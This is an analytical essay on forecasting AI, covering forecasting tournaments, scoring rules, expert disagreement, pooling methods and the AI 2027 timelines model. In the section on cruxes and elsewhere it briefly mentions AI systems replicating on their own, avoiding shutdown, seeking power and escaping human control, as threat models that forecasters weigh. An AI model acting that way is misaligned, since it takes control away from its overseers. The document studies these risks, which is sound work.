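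A scenario also describes a single path. Its authors may think that path more likely than any other single path and still expect events to take longer on average. Lifland's own median for a similar coding milestone was 2030, years after the scenario's date. Events have moved more slowly than the scenario described, which is evidence against the scenario but not necessarily against his forecast.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
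|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Expected too little |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (LEAP's median expert) | At least 33% | Expected too little |
| Pace of progress after April 2025 | 100% (AI 2027) | 70–90% | Expected too much |
| Green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 | Expected too much |
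| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 (superforecasters), 0.60 (experts) | 0.01 | Expected too much |

The first two AI errors came from broad panels, and the third from a small group known for expecting rapid progress. A modeller who moved every AI forecast to an earlier date because the XPT's participants were too cautious would make the AI 2027 scenario less accurate. Any correction has to depend on who made the forecast, and it should be smaller if they have already learned from the error, as Steinhardt's machine learning researchers seem to have done.

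Published results are much more useful for forecasting benchmark scores than for forecasting public attention or Chinese government policy. Someone who has been right about benchmark scores is therefore not necessarily a good source for a parameter that depends on public attention or Chinese policy.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates of risk, or mostly high ones, a modeller could have favoured that view. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

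A correlation near zero can also arise when the accuracy scores are mostly luck. If risk beliefs are measured without error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4. With a reliability of 0.3, researchers would expect to observe 0.22. With a reliability of 0.1 they would expect 0.13, and a sample of 169 people needs a correlation of about 0.15 to pass the usual test of significance. Thirty-eight questions, several of them related, may not give a reliable score. The result therefore leaves open whether better forecasters have different views about 2100. It does mean that a modeller who gave more weight to the participants with the best short-run scores would end up with roughly the same estimate of long-run risk.

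Accuracy on short-run questions may also be only weakly connected to accuracy on long-run ones because the two test different beliefs. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about whether humans could control an AI system that outperformed them at everything. Only the second belief has much effect on an estimate of extinction risk, and benchmark scores won't show who is right about it.

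Consistent with this explanation, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence to support their existing views and do so more freely when no outcome will soon show whether they were right. This would also help explain why four months of discussion changed so few minds.

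The same participants overestimated how high other people's long-run estimates of AI risk would be. This is harder to explain by a sound theory of AI, since someone with an unusual view can know that it is unusual. But misjudging other people's opinions does not imply misjudging AI.

As with seed questions, short-run accuracy is more useful for a parameter such as the doubling time of AI time horizons than for steps nobody has observed yet, such as whether AI systems that escape human control would cause a catastrophe.

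### Forecasts that researchers scored after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, as a side project to his research on political experts, Philip Tetlock asked a few forecasters for long-range predictions. By 2022 he could score the predictions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with well-educated people from other fields on questions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

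One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with at least one test explosion. The other, used only in 1997, was about whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country and chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

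The table shows their 25-year Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change later occurred. No forecaster could have known that share at the time.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base-rate rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

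Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than outsiders. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while outsiders gave 52% and 13%. Across all three periods, specialists were wrong 23% of the time when they put the chance above 50%, compared with 45% for outsiders, so they had not simply predicted proliferation everywhere. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

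Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may lie in how well specialists in each field understand their subject. Building a bomb requires known materials and engineering, so specialists can identify which countries are able to build one and then ask which have a strong enough motive. They suggest that the answers to a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. Political scientists have no equally dependable list of questions for predicting when a border will move.

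AI forecasting involves both kinds of parameter. The supply of chips and electricity for training AI depends on factories and power plants that take years to build, so specialists may well have a lasting advantage in forecasting it. The question of how governments and companies will respond to an AI accident seems more like the question about borders.

On five-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists scored 0.02, no better than the rule that nothing would change. They beat the rules only at 10 and 25 years, after more countries had tested weapons. The XPT's participants also failed to beat simple rules on its first 38 questions, which resolved within about three years. On slow-moving subjects, this may be partly because little had happened yet.

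Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists. All the nuclear outcomes occurred in India, Pakistan and North Korea. For unlikely events, forecasters had to choose either 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. None of the outsiders had been selected for forecasting accuracy, so the study cannot show whether specialists would have beaten superforecasters.

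Sceptics of long-range forecasting can also object that a calm period made the questions easy. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists still led when only the hard cases were counted. They also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and the lead grew slightly. They accept that their choice of subjects favoured forecasters and propose that sceptics help choose the questions next time.

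Other evidence on long horizons is mostly indirect. *How feasible is long range forecasting* extrapolated from the Good Judgment Project's short-term questions and found the results compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons. The same results are also compatible with many other rates of decline. Past long-range forecasts offer little help, because forecasters often worded them too vaguely to score and seldom attached probabilities.

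### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors show up before any outcome arrives. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% annual risk gives a 63% risk over a century. People often adjust too little for the length of the period, so their estimate for a century may be hardly higher than their estimate for a decade.

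In 1997 Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with what the formula gives if their ten-year answer is correct and the risk stays constant.

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Implied by their 10-year answer | Other forecasters | Implied by their 10-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | | 13% | |
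| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages roughly follow the formula, while the outsiders' averages rise much more slowly. Applying the formula to an average exaggerates the gap when group members disagree, as the outsiders did. Someone may also have good reasons to expect the risk to fall. Even so, an outsider who gave these answers should be able to explain why it would.

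A modeller can run the same check on experts who estimate AI risk. An expert who gives a 5% annual chance of a serious AI incident and a 10% chance over ten years needs to explain the difference, because a constant 5% annual chance compounds to about 40% over ten years. The check finds estimates that cannot all go into the same model, though consistent estimates may still all be wrong.

### When the event never happens

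There was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists' lower estimates scored better. But if the true chance of war in the first ten years had been 13%, as the outsiders estimated, the specialists' 5% would still have scored better in 87% of possible histories. A person who underestimates the chance of a rare disaster will usually have the better record until the disaster happens. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score than the outsiders on the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.85 against 0.73.

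The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and its experts put it at 6%. If humanity survives, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1, so even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement.

A researcher would need about 330 independent questions, all on events that did not occur, to favour a forecaster who gives each event a 0.1% chance over one who gives it 1% by 20 to 1. AI forecasters have no such set of separate catastrophes that might have occurred.

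The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on these probabilities. They accept that firm evidence of an existential risk might come too late to act on, but note that governments have to choose which speculative dangers to take seriously and spend little effort on alien invasions, for example. They object that stating a guess as a probability makes it look like a measurement, and they apply this objection to forecasts of distant, unique or rare events, except in purely physical systems. The exception makes sense because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws without having seen it hit anything, whereas nobody has such laws for AI.

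In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, defended probabilities as useful for policy alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. One of her reasons is that people who state probabilities about AI progress can be held accountable, because they build up a record that others can check, whereas a forecaster who only says that AI "could" be dangerous can never be wrong.

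This answers part of the objection. Readers can use records like the XPT's to hold forecasters to account for their predictions of benchmark scores, but the near-zero correlations give no grounds for trusting estimates of extinction risk on the same basis. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against a single headline probability of catastrophe and weaker against estimates of parameters such as the growth of computing power, which forecasters can check against measurements within a year or two and then correct.

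Another reader replied that anyone who distrusts a high estimate of AI risk because forecasts are unreliable should be equally wary of claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would increase the danger. The reader was happy to accept policies that make sense over a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A modeller could similarly run the model with several values for a disputed step and report which decisions change.

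XPT participants also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, a question that should tell the groups apart sooner. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he does not. It also depends on Bostrom's judgement as well as on AI.

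### Reciprocal scoring

If no outcome will arrive in time, researchers can still score people on how well they predict one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed asking forecasters to predict the forecasts of another skilled group. In a simple version, the organiser recruits two groups that cannot communicate and gives both the same question. Each member of the first group submits a number r, and the organiser later compares it with the second group's median m:

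score = −(r − m)²

The highest possible score is 0, for matching the median exactly. The organiser scores the second group the same way against the first group's median, so both groups can be scored without waiting for the event.

Teams trying to match each other's answers need an answer they will all converge on. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this should be the truth. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to predict them is to work out the most accurate answer. Researchers can also use this matching method for questions about what would happen under different policies, where at most one of the alternatives will ever occur.

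Karger, Monrad and their colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring or to scoring against the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. So, at least on questions that resolve, rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts can motivate careful work about as well as rewarding them for predicting events.

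The test cannot show that this holds for questions about 2100. On short-run questions, both groups can look up the same data and have good reason to expect each other to do so. On extinction by 2100, they may know more about each other's reputations than about the event. Superforecasters are known for low estimates of AI risk, so another group could predict their estimates well just by knowing this, without studying AI.

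Suppose a forecaster believes that a harm has a 10% chance of happening but expects the other group's median to be 1%. She maximizes her score by reporting 1%. If everyone in both groups believes 10% but expects the others to say 1%, they will all report 1% and receive perfect scores, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the chance is 1%.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's answer can discourage them from reporting a better forecast of their own. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. An expert who privately put the chance at 8.6%, but was scored on predicting the superforecasters' answer, would have done best to report 2.3%, even though 8.6% was the better forecast. The incentive to leave out information is strongest when only one person has it, because the other group's answer cannot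 reflect it. This is a serious drawback when some of the forecasters work at AI companies.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores and as a way to judge which explanations and short-run questions are most informative. They think it could be worthwhile even if it improved accuracy only modestly, and only for forecasts one to five years ahead. There is some evidence that people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody has established this for long-run ones.

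The safest way to elicit a model parameter is to ask each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the other group's estimate. The organiser can score the prediction without putting pressure on the person's own estimate. If an engineer estimates 10% and correctly predicts that the other group will say 1%, she evidently knows that she disagrees with them, and the modeller should ask her why before averaging her estimate with theirs.

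## Finding out where experts disagree instead of averaging them

A modeller who asks forecasters to explain their estimates may learn which assumption makes those estimates differ. The forecasters may also persuade one another, leaving less disagreement to average. The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, hoped for both, and offered participants money for accuracy and for persuading others.

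### Four months of argument in the XPT

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table gives each group's median probabilities for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means the world's population falling below 5,000. The experts in the last row specialised in AI.

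| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Measured in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Part of the gap on AI may exist because the superforecasters doubted that AI would become powerful this century. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that after the tournament, when the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still a third of the 3% that the experts gave without being told to assume AGI. The groups must therefore disagree about what AGI would do as well as about when it will arrive.

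Knowledge of AI cannot fully explain the gap either. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which AI specialists have no special knowledge of. Some people may be more inclined to expect disasters of any kind, and recruitment may have put more of them in the expert group. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as an existential risk. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

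Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, said the tournament spread the arguments over 59 questions when he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply to a written comment.

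The format probably does not explain all of the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten points out that the groups gave similar answers on questions where past events were informative, such as global warming, and disagreed about events that had never happened. When the organisers asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

If the format was the main reason the disagreement persisted, a smaller group that discussed only AI should have come closer to agreement. But Karger and colleagues suspect that people mostly look for evidence that supports their existing views, in which case a better format would change little.

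### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and gave them eight weeks to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute's summary of the 2024 report by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Participants read, made forecasts, and held discussions online and by video call, spending a median of 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned.

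Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

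The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. To measure how informative a crux is, the organisers need three estimates from each person: the probability that the event happens, the probability of catastrophe if it does, and the probability of catastrophe if it does not.

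In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The probability-weighted average of the two is 25%, as consistent beliefs require. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux about this informative. The institute estimates that such a crux is 5% to 10% as valuable as asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will occur.

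A question that brings two people's views closer together is harder to find. Suppose a concerned forecaster and a sceptic consider whether evaluators will find certain dangerous capabilities in an AI system by 2030.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 80% | 20% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 28% | 3% | 25 |
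| Estimate of catastrophe if they do not | 13% | 0.5% | 12.5 |

If the true chance of the finding is 50%, midway between their answers, the expected gap is about 19 points, a fifth smaller than it is now. But if the two forecasters had agreed on that chance, the expected gap would not have shrunk, however strongly each would react to the result, because neither expects their own estimate to move on average. A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only when people also disagree about how it will turn out.

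This makes one of the XPT's results discouraging. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out. Learning how those indicators turned out was therefore unlikely to reconcile the two groups.

One of the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% has raised their estimate tenfold, but this barely changes a gap measured in percentage points. The effects of several cruxes also cannot simply be added together, because the institute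 does not know how strongly the answers depend on one another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to represent such links in *Conditional Trees* by having experts build simplified networks of forecasting questions.

The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes, although people often bring them up in debates about AI risk. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

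### What the two sides still disputed

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain and how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

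Much of the dispute is about timing. Asked when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

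The sceptics' 0.12% depends on their belief that AI will take centuries to displace humans, so it would be the wrong number for a model that assumes a much faster transition or runs past 2100.

The disagreement about timing reflects different choices of historical comparison. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. It is hard to think of an observation by 2030 that would show which comparison is better.

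The project had 11 people on each side, all selected for their disagreement, so it doesn't show how common these views are among experts or superforecasters. It does give a modeller a list of parameters to ask about separately.

### Separating AI progress from its effects

Researchers can also locate a disagreement statistically, by asking people for forecasts under different assumptions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

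Participants forecast US economic growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who are working or looking for work) and other measures for 2030 and 2050. They first made forecasts that took everything into account, then made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants also gave each scenario a probability. On average, the economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%.

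The table shows each group's median forecasts for around 2050.

| Group | Annual growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists and AI specialists differed by only half a percentage point in their overall growth forecasts, but by 1.8 points in their forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress. No group's median came close to the roughly 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity.

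In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this on the economists' forecasts in four steps:

1. They fitted a distribution to each economist's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile, both overall and for the rapid scenario.
2. They worked out what each economist must believe about slow or moderate progress. For example, someone who expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, and gives that scenario a 14% chance, must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86 = 2.3% otherwise.
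3. They pooled the distributions in a mixture, equivalent to drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then an outcome.
4. They divided the variance of the mixture according to its source.

The second step gave a negative variance, which is impossible, for 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question. The researchers excluded these distributions. The table shows the resulting shares of the variance, with the two kinds of individual uncertainty combined.

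| Economists' forecast | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About growth in 2030, 98% of the disagreement is over what will happen at a given level of AI progress. Karger and colleagues disagree with Cunningham and conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI.

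Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. The same disagreement could account for much more of the variance in forecasts of an outcome that depended heavily on rapid progress, such as extinction caused by AI.

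Some of the 16.1% may also reflect ordinary economic disagreement unrelated to AI. Suppose two economists both think AI will have no effect on growth, but one expects 2% growth and the other 3% because they disagree about immigration. The method would count their whole disagreement as one about outcomes within a scenario.

Each scenario also combines progress in research, coding and robotics, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

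Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests which parameters someone modelling economic growth could ask experts about directly. Economists with similar views on AI progress disagreed about how quickly AI would spread through the economy, how soon productivity would rise afterwards and whether new jobs would replace lost ones.

### The case for keeping the views apart

David Keith argued in 1996, and Granger Morgan in 2014, that analysts should often not combine estimates from experts who hold different theories. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the concerned group expected AI to be in charge by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The average is about 2248, which is roughly two centuries from each group's date and fits neither group's theory.

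Keith also objected that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side by design, so an equal-weighted average of all 22 would reflect that design more than the strength of either side's arguments.

Averaging cannot resolve some disagreements. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises of each side into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If one expert counts only extinction as a catastrophe and another includes the collapse of civilisation, they have answered different questions. A moral disagreement about how much to sacrifice for future generations affects what people should do about a risk, but it should not change their estimates of its probability.

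An average can also hide what a decision depends on. For example, a government might be considering two policies. A long pause in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe, and the government considers it worthwhile if the risk falls by at least 1 percentage point. A testing programme would cut the risk by a tenth, and is cheap enough to be worthwhile if the risk falls by at least 0.01 percentage points. The table uses the final medians from the adversarial collaboration and two common pooling rules.

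| Estimate used | Risk by 2100 | Reduction from the pause | Reduction from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.06 points | 0.012 points |
| Concerned group | 20% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Linear pool | 10.1% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.85 points | 0.17 points |

Testing is worthwhile under every estimate, so the government can start it without settling the dispute. The pause is worthwhile under the concerned group's estimate and the linear pool, but not under the other two. A government that saw only one pooled number would not know that its decision about the pause depended on the pooling rule.

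Disagreements about risk do not always lead to different decisions. In the XPT, the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was nearly eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Yet when participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

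### The reply: someone has to choose the weights

The government in the example still has to decide about the pause, and the two theories give opposite advice. If it gives the concerned group's view a weight of w, the expected reduction in risk is

0.5 × [20w + 0.12(1 − w)] percentage points

which reaches 1 point when w is about 9.5%. If the government goes by expected reductions and rejects the pause, it is acting as though the concerned group's view deserves less than 9.5% of the weight, whether or not it has ever thought about weights. An analyst who publishes the two views separately has only passed the weighting on to the reader. That reader probably knows less about the experts than the analyst does, and may simply pick the expert whose answer is most convenient.

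This is a good argument for weighting the theories eventually, but the analyst can first work out what each theory implies. An analyst who runs the model separately for each theory can report both results and the weight at which the decision changes. The reader then only has to judge whether the concerned group's view deserves more or less than 9.5% weight, which is easier than giving it an exact probability. Analysts who need a single distribution for a later calculation can still combine the results, and readers who prefer other weights can use their own.

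Pooling does less harm when disagreement is a small part of the total uncertainty, as in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement accounts for about 40% of the variance. Participation was 62% in early 2026, and the economists' pooled forecast gives about a one-in-seven chance that it will fall below 45% if AI progress is rapid. A reader who sees only the pooled forecast cannot tell whether most economists think this has some chance of happening or a few think it is likely.

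## AI timeline models that run on forecasters' parameters

A modeller can keep rival views separate by running the same model several times, each time with a different person's parameters. The timelines model behind the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, worked this way. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same quantities separately, and the same code turned each set of estimates into a forecast. The authors have since replaced the model, so its dates are no longer current. But they published the estimates, the reasons for them and the later corrections, so readers can compare how much each mattered.

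The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI system that would let a company run 30 agents for every human research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder of the group's later forecasts.

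The model had two versions. The simpler one extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a threshold. Lifland put more weight on the other, "benchmarks and gaps", which also accounted for the ways real work is harder than a benchmark.

### From a benchmark to a date

The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with automatic scoring. The model had four steps:

1. Estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench, meaning that it reaches about the score the best human could get with eight hours per task.
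2. Estimate how many months AI would need, at the 2024 rate of progress, to cross each of seven gaps between saturating RE-Bench and being a superhuman coder. Add them up.
3. Convert the total into calendar time, allowing for AI to speed up AI research along the way.
4. Adjust for slower growth in computing power and research staff later in the decade, and for companies having better models internally than they have released.

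For the first step, a curve fitted to past scores gave a date in 2026. The forecasters treated this as evidence and gave their own 80% intervals. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch both used September 2025 to January 2031, so their final dates differ because of the later steps.

The first of the seven gaps is the length of task that AI can handle. Lifland's middle estimates were that AI would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours when it saturated RE-Bench, that this horizon would be doubling every three months at that point, and that it would have to reach about 89 hours to cross the gap. That takes five doublings, or about 15 months. The simulation also allowed for uncertainty in all three numbers and for doublings that speed up or slow down, and its median time to cross the gap was 18 months.

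For the other six gaps, the forecasters estimated the number of months directly. The model treated each estimate as a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It suits a quantity that cannot be negative and could be many times larger than expected. If the 80% interval runs from a to b, then

median = √(a × b)

Lifland's interval for learning to work without external feedback was 0.8 to 45 months, which gives a median of 6 months. The mean is about 21 months because a few very long outcomes pull it up.

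The formula also means that a forecaster who lowers the bottom of an interval to express more doubt lowers the median too. Jurkovic first estimated the same gap at 12 to 24 months, then cut this to 6 to 12 months because he expected earlier progress to have already covered about half of it. He then widened the range to between 0.5 and 18 months, partly because skills learned on easily checked tasks might carry over. The median of that interval is 3 months, half the low end of his 6-to-12-month estimate.

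The gaps are also linked, so if AI is slow to learn to handle large codebases, it will probably be slow to learn to work without feedback as well. For each simulation, the model therefore drew a set of random numbers with a correlation of 0.7, converted them to percentiles, and used the value at that percentile in each gap's distribution. The chance that three gaps all take longer than their medians is 12.5% if they are independent and 31% with a correlation of 0.7. The correlation makes very early and very late dates more likely. Its value is also a judgment, but the forecasters did not give separate estimates of it.

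To convert progress to calendar time, the model assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI tripled the speed of algorithmic progress and computing power grew at the same rate as before, overall progress would be twice as fast, and ten months of progress at the 2024 rate would take five months. Lifland's median estimate was that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The model raised the speed gradually from its starting value as AI crossed the gaps.

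### What FutureSearch thought would take longer

The table shows each forecaster's median for each gap, in months at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch's column combines the answers of two people.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without external feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
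| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown further gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are useful for locating the disagreement, but they are not the model's output. The median of a total is usually higher than the sum of the medians when the distributions have long upper tails, and the model also has to add the time to saturate RE-Bench and allow for AI speeding up research. The full simulations gave these dates:

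| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median from the model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| 80% interval from the model | 2025 to after 2050 | 2025 to 2044 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Median after adjusting for other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than Lifland did, but its total is 32 months higher than his because it expected the other gaps to take longer to close. The largest differences were for working without feedback (12 months more) and unknown further gaps (9 months more).

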